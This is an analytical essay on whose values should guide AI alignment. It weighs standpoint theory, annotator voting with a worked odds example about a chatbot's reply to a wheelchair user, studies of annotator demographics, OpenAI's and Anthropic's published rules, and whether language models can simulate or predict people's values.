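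The argument shows that the values of those affected should *prevail* only if we also assume that whoever knows most about a harm should decide how much it matters compared with everything else. Suppose Joan's friend Peter performs stand-up comedy and wants a chatbot to help him write jokes about his own wheelchair. Joan tells the developer that strangers repeat such jokes to her at bus stops. Peter believes her because strangers do the same to him, but he and Joan disagree about whether this is reason enough for the chatbot to refuse. Joan's experience shows that the jokes cause harm, but not that the harm outweighs Peter's freedom to write his act.

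Someone could defend the further premise on grounds of fairness, arguing that people who have to live with a rule have the best claim to decide it. Villagers might claim a say over a new road for that reason, even if they know nothing about roads. This argument is respectable, but it doesn't depend on standpoint theory, and it gives Peter a claim as well, since he also has to live with the rule.

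Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, wants to go beyond consulting affected communities and give them "interpretive sovereignty", the authority to say what their values mean. She doubts that technical skill qualifies machine learning researchers to define other people's values. One of her examples is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali. A man may stake much of his annual income, at even odds, on a visibly outmatched bird. Someone who inferred his values from his choices would conclude that he was bad with money and miss that he was supporting his allies and saving face.

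The example is good evidence that outsiders misread what people care about, and that the people themselves can correct them. It is much weaker evidence that a community's values should govern, because its members can disagree about those values. Women may not take part in the cockfights, and a gambler's wife might understand why he bets and still wish he didn't.

### A vote among a hundred annotators

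A developer who accepts even the modest conclusion must still decide how to combine the judgements of the people affected with everyone else's. Much depends on the method, as an invented example shows.

A woman who has recently started using a wheelchair asks a chatbot whether she should apply for a job in a fourth-floor office. The chatbot calls her an inspiration and suggests she look for work she can do from home. The developer asks 100 annotators whether this reply is harmful, meaning that replies like it would lead wheelchair users to give up on jobs they could do. That is a factual question, though hard to check. Nineteen of the 95 annotators who can walk call the reply harmful, as do 4 of the 5 who use wheelchairs. That makes 23 votes out of 100, so by majority vote the reply is harmless.

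Suppose the reply was equally likely to be harmful or harmless before the vote. Suppose also that annotators who can walk are right 60 per cent of the time and wheelchair users 80 per cent of the time, whether the reply is harmful or harmless. A wheelchair user is then four times as likely to call a harmful reply "harmful" as a harmless one (0.8 divided by 0.2), so each "harmful" vote from a wheelchair user multiplies the odds of harm by 4. One of the five wheelchair users votes "harmless", which cancels one of the four "harmful" votes. The remaining three multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

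Each outsider's vote changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). But 76 outsiders said "harmless" and 19 said "harmful", a net 57 votes for harmless. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, those votes together multiply the odds by 1.5^57, or about 11 billion. The wheelchair users' factor of 64 is far too small to offset that.

The outsiders' mistakes may not be independent, though. Perhaps they have all seen the same films that portray disabled people as brave, and none has ever asked an employer to move a meeting downstairs. If they share one blind spot, 95 of them tell the developer little more than one would. If the developer counts them as a single vote for "harmless", the odds that the reply is harmful are 64 divided by 1.5, or about 43 to 1.

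| Whose mistakes are independent | Outsiders' votes | Wheelchair users' votes | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 11 billion to 1 for harmless | 64 to 1 for harmful | 170 million to 1 for harmless |
| Only the wheelchair users' | 1.5 to 1 for harmless | 64 to 1 for harmful | 43 to 1 for harmful |
| Nobody's within either group | 1.5 to 1 for harmless | 4 to 1 for harmful | 2.7 to 1 for harmful |

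So even if the wheelchair users have better insight, the developer needs reason to think that an error is widely shared among the outsiders before overruling the majority. If the outsiders' votes count as even 11 independent votes for harmless, the reply is more likely harmless than not. Wheelchair users can share errors too. If all five belong to the same campaign group and have discussed replies like this one, their votes may count as little more than one independent vote, and the odds that the reply is harmful fall below 3 to 1.

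Something seems to be wrong with the first row. If the outsiders judged independently and were right 60 per cent of the time, about 57 of them would call a harmful reply harmful, and about 38 would mistakenly call a harmless one harmful. Only 19 called the reply harmful. Either they are much better at this question than the example assumes, or something they have in common is pushing them towards the same answer, and the developer cannot tell which from their agreement.

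### Asking for reasons

The developer could find out more by asking the annotators why they answered as they did. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) recommend this in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, as part of a broader argument against discarding disagreement. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when a step in building an AI system suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. In one of their examples, a majority vote on what counts as hate speech can discard the judgements of the annotators best placed to recognize it.

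Fazelpour and Fleisher also explain why members of a group might make the same mistakes. People from different backgrounds tend to bring different knowledge and approaches to a problem, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. People from similar backgrounds tend to overestimate how much they already agree and leave out things the others need to hear. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect a mix of backgrounds to help most with complex or uncertain questions and to make little difference to routine ones.

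Fazelpour and Fleisher dispute the view, held by many researchers, that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks, where no answer is correct. They describe an evaluator who alone knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a model's output to violate someone's privacy. She correctly judges that the output is a privacy threat, but a majority vote would treat her judgment as an outlier.

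They propose letting annotators give reasons and respond to each other's. In the invented example, a wheelchair user might write that the chatbot never asked whether the building has a lift, and some of the 76 might realize that they had pictured a staircase. If most of the 76 had done the same, the developer would have found the shared error and would no longer have to guess how much weight to give the outsiders' votes. The developer could also give less weight to a wheelchair user who had misread the question.

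Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that discussion is slow and can cause friction, and that people may keep quiet to fit in. They suggest arranging who sees whose views, because bringing everyone into one conversation is not always the best way to share them. One persuasive annotator could also talk the rest into a new shared mistake. Collecting everyone's first answer before anyone sees anyone else's reasons would at least record what they thought on their own.

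Fazelpour and Fleisher also want developers to record disagreements that survive discussion, because these disagreements are a reason to be less confident in a system trained on the answers. That is sensible, but the chatbot still has to tell the woman something about the job. The record gives better information to whoever decides what the chatbot should tell her, but it doesn't settle who should make that decision.

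### When values become preferences

When annotators compare replies, developers usually record their choices but not their reasons. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to an economic theory of value. On that theory, a person has a stable ranking of outcomes, her choices reveal it, and she is rational if she seeks the highest average payoff by that ranking. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with values and report that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximizing utility. In 91 per cent, the researchers did not say whose values they meant.

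These percentages are rough. The team began with four influential works and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. At least three of the four are about training models on human preferences or feedback, so papers citing them were likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility is unsurprising, because maximizing a score is part of the standard training method.

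Two people rated each paper, and they often disagreed. Raters agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than luck. This measure tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, so the ratings are probably better than 0.22 suggests. But raters agreed just 51 per cent of the time on whether values were static or could change.

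Still, failing to say whose values are involved is a problem, and some researchers have admitted it. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper that described its method for training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as matching the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

The critique matters to the reconstructed argument because a record of preferences doesn't distinguish what annotators know from what they like. One annotator may reject the fourth-floor reply because she has watched friends take such advice and regret it, and another because he finds the word "inspiration" sickly. Both rejections look the same in the data. A developer who treats what wheelchair users know as a taste is likely to average it with everyone else's tastes.

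Relying on people's preferences can also understate a harm. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept having little, and so want less. A man turned down by twenty employers might prefer the reply that tells him to stay at home. So asking disadvantaged people what they would choose is a poor substitute for asking what happens to them.

Smart and colleagues go too far when they say that training on preferences commits researchers to believing that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. A teacher can mark essays out of twenty without believing that good writing is one quantity. But a pupil told only that she got eleven doesn't know what to do differently, and neither does a developer who knows only that 23 annotators disliked a reply.

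### Fair principles and equal votes

Better information about values would not end disagreement about them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Smart and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that this disagreement is the central difficulty, and that developers should not try to solve it by finding the true morality and building it into machines. Because reasonable people differ about how to live, even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else by argument and would have to impose it on them. Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people who disagree can each accept as fair, and considered several ways to find them.

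One approach is to look for values people already share, such as support for human rights. A religious believer may support these rights because she thinks life is sacred, and her neighbour because he thinks they prevent suffering. But people agree less as the principles become more useful. More people accept a right not to be attacked than a right to services, and neither right is enough to decide whether a chatbot should call a job applicant an inspiration. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency. But these words meant different things in different guidelines, and companies had written more of the guidelines than any other kind of organization.

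Another approach comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what their position in society would be. Someone who might turn out to use a wheelchair has a reason to guard against the fourth-floor reply. Gabriel suggested that people choosing this way might insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. This would give great weight to the interests of disadvantaged people without assuming that they know more than anyone else.

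But the people choosing would still need to know what to guard against. If none of them had any idea what it is like to look for work in a wheelchair, they might ask for a kinder tone when applicants need accurate information about lifts and employers' duties. The two approaches are therefore more complementary than competing, because people exposed to a harm can explain how it works and a fair procedure can determine how much weight it gets.

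The procedure might be a vote, which treats people as equals and can lead the losers to accept the result as legitimate. But sometimes a majority would prefer a different option whichever one wins. Suppose three people vote on whether a chatbot should write jokes about disability always, never, or only after asking who they are for. The first ranks the options always, ask, never. The second ranks them ask, never, always. The third, who mainly wants a simple rule, ranks them never, always, ask. Two of the three prefer "always" to "ask", two prefer "ask" to "never", and two prefer "never" to "always". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable.

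A more practical problem for wheelchair users is that there are few of them. With equal votes, the 95 annotators who don't use wheelchairs would decide whether a harm exists that only the five wheelchair users have experienced. Equal votes are much easier to defend for deciding how much a known harm should matter, but even then a majority might accept a harm that falls on other people. People who want to settle such questions by voting therefore have reason to adopt some protections for minorities that a vote can't override.

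### The demand for neutrality

Some governments would prefer AI systems to take no side. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants government contracts may find it simpler to train one model for everybody.

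A developer who asks wheelchair users whether a reply would put them off applying for a job is trying to find out a fact, and a neutral chatbot needs facts as much as any other. This is true even though a supporter of the order might regard the reconstructed argument as ideology because part of it comes from feminist theory. Disadvantaged people also have reason to want the neutrality that the order demands, since a company that can push its politics on millions of users might not always share their views.

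Neutrality is harder to apply when people disagree about whether something is a fact or a political opinion. Joan may say that employers discriminate against disabled applicants, while an employer may say that she is describing ordinary caution about costs. If the chatbot avoids the subject as too political, the employer gets what he wanted. Giving both views equal space is not always neutral either. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe a proposal to present competing views equally when they are equally well justified, but in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus, because equal space would then exaggerate the support for outlying views. Whoever decides which case applies needs to know a good deal about employers and disabled applicants.

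### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its headings as of 2025, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Uphold fairness". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from businesses that build products on its models, and from users, and that when they conflict the model should follow the one with the higher authority. A few rules are fixed, such as the one against helping anyone make a bomb, but most are defaults that a user can change. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to for fun, despite a default against abuse.

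OpenAI says it does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. Training them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would, it says, put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it accepts that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves values. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from different departments approves the final version.

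This arrangement suits Peter, who wants jokes about himself and can ask for them. It does less for people who are affected by a reply but are not part of the conversation. If a manager asks a chatbot whether to interview a wheelchair user for a job on the fourth floor, the applicant cannot instruct the chatbot. She depends on OpenAI's rules, and therefore on whether the people who wrote them understood what happens to applicants like her.

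For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of a series of prompts and explain their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to its reading of the Model Spec, and on average the people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political and sexual content and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, adopted some after internal review and set others aside.

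The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation, and some of that agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on data about human preferences. OpenAI chose the prompts, and every participant had to be able to read English. More importantly for the reconstructed argument, the researchers concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd. That is a reasonable way to choose defaults for everyone, but it could easily miss a harm that only 5 people in 100 recognize. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants matter and says it hopes to study them.

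In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a document it calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards explaining to the model why it should act in certain ways. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, work that human annotators often do. The document's wording therefore influences many judgements that no person makes individually.

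*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* observes that the document prohibits some conduct that almost everyone condemns but otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. It attributes this partly to Anthropic wanting people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. This answer to "whose values?" is close to the neutrality that the US order demands, and it has the same difficulty with facts that people regard as political.

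Anthropic says it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read and preferred precision to accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that this marginalizes people and underplays how the document affects them, and points out that OpenAI wrote its Model Spec primarily for human readers. The intended reader matters less than Shany suggests, since a manual for surgeons can put patients first. But patients who want to object to the manual have to be able to understand it, and Joan likewise has to be able to understand a document that influences what a chatbot tells her employer if she wants to object to it.

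Publishing such documents at least lets outsiders check whether a company's models do what it promises, provided that somebody does so. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company said its method aligned the models with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

### Choosing whom to ask

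A developer who accepts the reconstructed argument still has to choose which wheelchair users to ask. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that simply recruiting more annotators who use wheelchairs confuses a standpoint with a demographic category, since some recruits may never have done the work needed to achieve a standpoint. The developer could then miss what a standpoint would have revealed, yet feel confident of having included it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have done that work.

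Their advice is open to Táíwò's worry that a group's most advantaged members end up speaking for it. The director of a disability charity may understand employment law thoroughly and have forgotten what it is like to be turned down for a job in a shop. But she may also know from hundreds of letters that the same thing happens in many towns, which no single applicant could know. A developer can ask a broad sample of wheelchair users, including people who have never joined any organisation, what happened when they applied for jobs. It can then ask the charity why the same thing keeps happening, and check the charity's explanation against the sample's answers.

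Members of the group will also disagree, and the right response depends on what they disagree about. If four wheelchair users say that the fourth-floor reply would put people off and one says it wouldn't, more evidence may show who is right. If Joan and Peter agree about the effects of jokes but disagree about whether the jokes are worth it, more evidence about wheelchairs is unlikely to help. Wheelchair users then have no single set of values that could prevail. The developer might let users choose for themselves when the choice affects nobody else, and use a fair procedure when it affects others.

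The last objection is that there is no need to seek out members of a group, because outsiders can achieve standpoints too. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that outsiders can, but only if they gain experience of resisting the relevant oppression and take part in inquiry with members of the group. Few annotators who can walk will have done either, but the judgments of those who have should carry more weight than those of other annotators who can walk.

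The developer could identify the best judges by testing everyone, including wheelchair users, on replies whose effects are already known, perhaps because researchers followed up with the people who received them. A nurse with thirty years on a spinal ward might do better than some of the wheelchair users, and her vote on the fourth-floor reply should then count for more than theirs. But the test needs correct answers, and somebody has to get them by asking wheelchair users whether they applied for the job.

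## Whose judgements train AI systems, and whether models can stand in for people

In the invented vote on the fourth-floor reply, wheelchair users disagreed with the other annotators by design. Real annotators may not divide so neatly. To find out, researchers record annotators' age, ethnicity and other characteristics along with their ratings. The annotators usually rate whether a text is toxic (abusive, hateful or stereotyping) or whether a request to a chatbot is harmful.

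### Whether annotators' positions change their ratings

Earlier studies mostly found that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements. In 2021 Kumar and colleagues reported that even mildly religious people were more likely to give online comments high toxicity scores. In 2022 Goyal and colleagues found that Black and LGBTQ+ annotators judged toxic language aimed at their own groups differently from outsiders. Researchers have since studied the direction of such differences and how much they explain, with less clear-cut results.

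For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5 per cent of the posts. In posts about Asian people, outsiders tended to miss harm that members saw. But in posts about women or about Black, Jewish or LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none.

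A shared blind spot can also make outsiders too protective. Well-meaning raters who can walk might mark Peter's jokes about his own wheelchair as abusive, and a filter trained on their ratings would stop him from posting his act.

The figure of 27.5 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of group membership, because each majority comes from only three people. If everyone, member or not, had a one in five chance of calling a post toxic, two sets of three people would still reach different majorities about 19 per cent of the time. Members' and outsiders' ratings did differ by more than chance would explain, so some of the disagreement is real.

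Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as correct. This is reasonable, since they asked how a post would affect the group, but it means the study cannot show whether members know better than outsiders. Outsiders who disagreed with members were wrong by definition, as are viewers in studies of empathic accuracy who disagree with the person they watch.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how far people's characteristics explain their individual ratings of harm. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). One request that divided people asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The researchers also recorded ten facts about each person, including education, politics and experience of toxicity online, and gave everyone questionnaires on values,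 moral views and empathy.

All these traits together explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Allowing for combinations of traits, such as politics with experience of toxicity, raised this to 6.9 per cent. The content of the requests explained 27 per cent.

Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the variation in ratings, because most of it comes from some requests being plainly worse than others. But even setting aside the 27 per cent that content explains, traits account for only about 3 per cent of the rest, or 9 per cent with combinations. They also report that 10 of their 13 measures of people's traits were statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their model allowed for some requests attracting higher ratings than others but not for some people giving high ratings throughout. It therefore treated one person's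 150 ratings almost as if 150 people had given them.

A small group can hold a very different view even when membership of it explains little of the variation in ratings, so it would be a mistake for a developer to conclude from the 2.3 per cent that it needn't record who its annotators are. Suppose 5 annotators in 100 use wheelchairs and rate the fourth-floor reply 20 points more harmful than the others do, on average. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, wheelchair use explains only about 3 per cent of the variation, despite the 20-point gap. Li and colleagues could not have found such a gap, since their ten facts did not include disability.

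They did find that annotators gave higher ratings to requests involving crime, self-harm or harm to children, and lower ones to requests involving psychological or social harm. The harm from the fourth-floor reply comes from discouraging someone, so annotators would probably rate it as mild even if it was serious.

Some characteristics predict ratings better, but asking about them is close to asking for the rating again. In *Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity ratings, the only annotator characteristics that mattered in all three portions of the data were how acceptable the annotator found the particular post and how strongly she thought it should be removed.

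Annotators can also be compared by how consistently they give higher scores to worse material. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that scores corresponded least to severity among raters who considered religion important, with a similar pattern among LGBTQ+ raters, and most among those aged 18 to 24. But the paper measured severity by the crowd's collective judgement, so an LGBTQ+ rater who recognized a slur that most people had never heard would look as unreliable as one who clicked at random.

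It may help to ask annotators separately about harm to themselves and harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators who scored AI-generated images this way agreed with one another somewhat more about harm to others. Women and non-White annotators gave higher harm scores, and their answers to the two questions differed less, perhaps because the images more often depicted people like them. As with the mermaid sign, Joan has more authority on whether a reply would hurt her than on whether it would hurt other wheelchair users, so a developer has good reason to keep the two answers separate.

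### Asking annotators to reflect on their position

A form that records an annotator's gender and ethnicity once cannot show whether either affected a particular rating. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators themselves. They recruited 30 people aged 19 to 67 through Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Seventeen described themselves as White and ten as Black. The researchers later interviewed five of the 30.

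Each worker first explained "social identity" in her own words and stated her ethnicity, gender and ability. Next she noted some good and bad effects of these on her life, for instance at work or in education. She then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary's job and one for a beauty product. Finally, she highlighted the passages in each that had seemed fair or unfair. She linked each passage to one or more aspects of her identity, which she chose from a list or added herself, and briefly explained how they had shaped her view.

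The answers include details that a demographic form would miss. One Black woman linked her view of the job advertisement to her gender and her view of the beauty advertisement to her ethnicity. Another rated the job "very fair", then noticed that it required native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. The beauty advertisement promised "flawless fairness". A woman who was unhappy with her skin said this promise made her feel good, while another took it to mean she was not pretty enough.

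Several workers volunteered claims of empathy. One wrote that her own psychological problems gave her a broader understanding of how people with mental disabilities "must see the world". A man who had never faced discrimination when applying for jobs said in an interview that he could "easily" put himself in the position of someone who had. Others were more cautious. One woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of the challenges disabled people face and tended to overlook their needs.

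A developer could give her judgement of the fourth-floor reply less weight because of her admission. That would be unfair if it gave the confident man's judgement more weight, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment with couples. The developer would do better to use such remarks to decide which questions to ask other people.

The method is also expensive. Workers spent 32 minutes on average, at £9 an hour, so each pair of ratings cost nearly £5. The exercise upset some workers, who recalled painful events from childhood or felt guilty about their advantages. Others gave up on reflecting, including a man who wrote only "Women" as his explanation. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the exercise only for difficult or high-stakes questions.

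The study had no comparison group that read the texts twice without the reflection, so we can't tell how much the reflection contributed. The woman who noticed the language requirement might have noticed it on any second reading. The researchers had also written obvious cues about gender into the two texts, and had just asked everyone to think about gender. People can be wrong about why they made a judgement. Someone who disliked an advertisement because it was badly written may still attribute her dislike to an aspect of her identity if she is expected to name one on the form.

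Even an honest and perceptive answer describes a perspective, not a standpoint, because these workers sat alone at their computers and could not compare experiences or learn that twenty other people had trouble with the same sentence.

The choice of texts also limits what annotators can record. Arzberger and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people's preferences vary much more than the replies that language models produce, partly because annotators usually choose between similar replies. If both replies tell the woman to look for a job she can do from home, even an annotator who reflects carefully on her own position cannot record that the chatbot should have asked about the lift.

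### Involving users and the public

Users often notice problems that no annotator was shown. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked how users might correct a language model while using it. They recruited 12 academic researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities through their own networks. All 12 discussed using language models as research assistants.

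For two weeks, participants kept a diary of times when a model's answer did not suit the situation. They recorded what they had asked, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that worked. Each participant then joined one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours, and described two diary entries, explained why they mattered and named the value at stake. The group sorted the problems into clusters, chose one and rewrote it as a goal. Participants then picked pictures that expressed how working towards this goal would feel, used them to find words for what the user would be doing, and sketched controls that would let the user do it.

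Some entries described plain errors, such as invented sources. Others described problems that took knowledge of the field to notice. One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another was planning research with vulnerable people, and the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would go against her approach of learning from lived experience. Someone with no training in research ethics might have followed this advice.

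The sketches included sliders for balancing one value against another and a map showing which part of the world an answer drew on, with a compass for changing direction. Some participants wanted to use the model less, and one proposed a daily limit. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that a user might adjust a model, try to understand its assumptions, decide when not to use it, or work with other users on shared rules.

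Nobody built or tested these controls, and participants struggled to turn a value such as human care into a button or slider. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and the study's small size. They also warn against making users responsible for repairing systems they did not build, since some participants did not want to learn to write better instructions. Like the defaults that users can change in OpenAI's Model Spec, these controls would do little for people who are affected by a reply but are not in the conversation.

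Developers can also invite the public to help write the rules that apply to everyone. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this in an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. The researchers turned statements with wide support into a list of principles and trained a small model on it. About half of the list overlapped with Anthropic's existing principles. On a test of social bias covering nine characteristics, including disability, the model trained on the public's list did better than a similar one trained on Anthropic's.

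One of the public's principles asked for replies that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said this research had led it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to its list. The longer constitution of January 2026 has since replaced that list.

This is a good example of a majority agreeing to protect a minority. But like other widely accepted principles, this one is very general. The annotators who approved of calling the applicant an inspiration may have thought the reply was understanding. To apply the principle to her question, someone has to know which replies wheelchair users find understanding.

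### Asking a model to answer for a group

A developer who can't find enough wheelchair users could instruct a language model to answer as one, and collect a thousand simulated opinions within hours for very little money. This practice is called demographic prompting. It usually consists of a sentence telling the model the age, gender, ethnicity or disability of the person it should imitate.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson give two reasons to distrust results obtained by using models in place of people. One concerns the text models learn from. Most of it does not state who wrote it, so a blind woman's restaurant review looks like anyone else's. Text that does mention blindness often comes from sighted people. A model told to answer as a blind person may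 therefore produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

The other reason is that training rewards a model for predicting likely words. When it answers on behalf of a group's members, its answers tend to cluster around the most typical one and vary less than the members' own. Joan and Peter disagree about jokes, but a model might attribute the same opinion to both.

The three researchers tested both predictions on four models, with 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities. They compared the models' answers with answers from people speaking for their own group and from outsiders imagining what that group would say. The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' and were less varied than real people's. The researchers add that prompting a model with an identity encourages the assumption that the identity shapes everything a person thinks. They found that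 some changes helped, such as using a name associated with a group instead of the group's label, or a setting that makes the model's output more random.

These were older models, including GPT-4, and newer ones may well imitate people better. But even a more capable model cannot easily infer the identity of writers who never mentioned it. The argument about training text is also the more worrying one for anyone who accepts the inversion thesis, because it suggests that asking a model to answer as a member of a demographic group can produce outsiders' views presented as the group's own.

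In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues had nine models judge how polite or offensive texts were. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, most models agreed more closely with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. Adding a group's profile did not reliably bring the models' judgements closer to that group's, and sometimes moved them further away.

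This is what one would expect from Li and colleagues' results. If a person's education, politics and other traits explain only a few per cent of her ratings, telling a model about those traits should do little to help it predict them. Li and colleagues found that models predicted ratings significantly better when adapted to individual people's judgements.

For their 2024 study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model then predicted people's answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves repeated their answers two weeks later. When given only demographic profiles, it was about 71 per cent as accurate. So a model can predict a person's answers much better from her own words than from her demographic category, but someone has to find and interview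 her first.

### A month of conversation with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) also gave a model people's own words, then asked those people what they thought of the results. The 20 participants were all in their twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and had a wide range of cultural backgrounds. Over about a month they chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was told to act like a curious friend. They sent an average of 159 messages each, about their work, families, meals and worries. They also filled in a standard 57-question survey of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature.

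In a long interview afterwards, each participant first explored a model's chart of the topics she had discussed in the conversations. Then she saw four answers to each of five questions, including what responsibilities wealthy people have and which three questions she would ask a possible friend. A model had written all four answers as if it were her. One was based on her conversations, one on her questionnaire scores and one on random values, and the fourth was meant to be her opposite. Without knowing which was which, she rated how much each sounded like her, from 1 to 6.

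On participants' own questions, the version that used their conversations averaged 4.83 and the opposite version 2.27. The other two versions are more informative. The one that used only 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, almost as high as the one with a month of conversation. The one with random values averaged 3.70, and some participants said it was agreeable enough to fit almost anyone. This suggests that much of what sounds like a particular person also sounds like many other people.

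The model also completed the values questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the conversations. Its value scores correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and 0 no relationship. On the six-point scale, its answers matched the participants' exactly 30 per cent of the time and were within one point 64 per cent of the time.

These figures depend both on what people in general value and on how one person differs from another. Most people rate caring for their friends above controlling others, so a model could produce a fair correlation without reading their conversations. Yun and colleagues also report agreement beyond chance for each value separately, which depends much more on telling participants apart. It ranged from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for the freedom to develop one's own ideas, and averaged about 0.25 over the 19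 values. The model could not tell participants apart on the freedom to develop one's own ideas, but three quarters of its answers were still within one point of theirs, presumably because nearly everyone gave similar answers.

The model wrongly rated wealth as unimportant to one man, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It also rated nature as unimportant to a participant who valued it very highly and had talked about meditation, which he thought obviously connected with nature. A woman had said that she lived as if embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her the top score for wanting to avoid being shamed. She rated herself much lower because she did not care what other people thought, which a friend could have learned by asking what she meant.

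Self-reports are not perfect either. One woman realized from the model's explanations that she had misread some of the questions. When comparing two unlabelled charts of their values, five of the 20 participants preferred the model's to the one from their own questionnaire. But an explanation can also persuade someone to accept a mistake. One man had given himself a high score for caring about his country's stability, while the model gave him a low score because the subject had never come up. After reading this explanation, he said that the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

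By the end, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may have thought so from the start. The largest shift in the surveys was on whether chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. Yun and colleagues note that they measured how participants perceived the model, and that a fluent explanation may have influenced those perceptions. As with ratings of a chatbot's empathy, a person can feel well understood by a system that has misjudged her.

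### Predicting, understanding and representing

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a thermometer, which shows the temperature without feeling warm. The comparison explains why someone might say that a model understands values but does not have them. It also suggests that prediction may require little understanding, because nobody would say that a thermometer understands the weather.

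A model can predict Joan's answers without understanding her values, just as a supermarket can predict that she will buy coffee on Fridays without knowing why. To understand her values, in the ordinary sense, the model would need at least to connect her answers with her reasons and apply those reasons to cases she has not discussed. If it has learned that she dislikes praise for "coping so well" because such praise lowers people's expectations of her, it should recognize the same problem when a reply calls a job applicant an inspiration. A model that has only learned that she dislikes the word "coping" will miss the problem. Researchers can test this kind of understanding with new cases whether or not a model has any experiences. A model that passed might still lack what-it-is-like knowledge of being praised in that way.

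Representing Joan is different again, because it requires her permission. Peter can represent her at a meeting if she has asked him to, even if he knows her views poorly, and she can complain afterwards about what he said. A pollster who predicted an election perfectly would have no right to cancel it and appoint the winner. Similarly, a developer can learn something useful about wheelchair users by predicting how they would vote on a rule, but this doesn't give them a vote.

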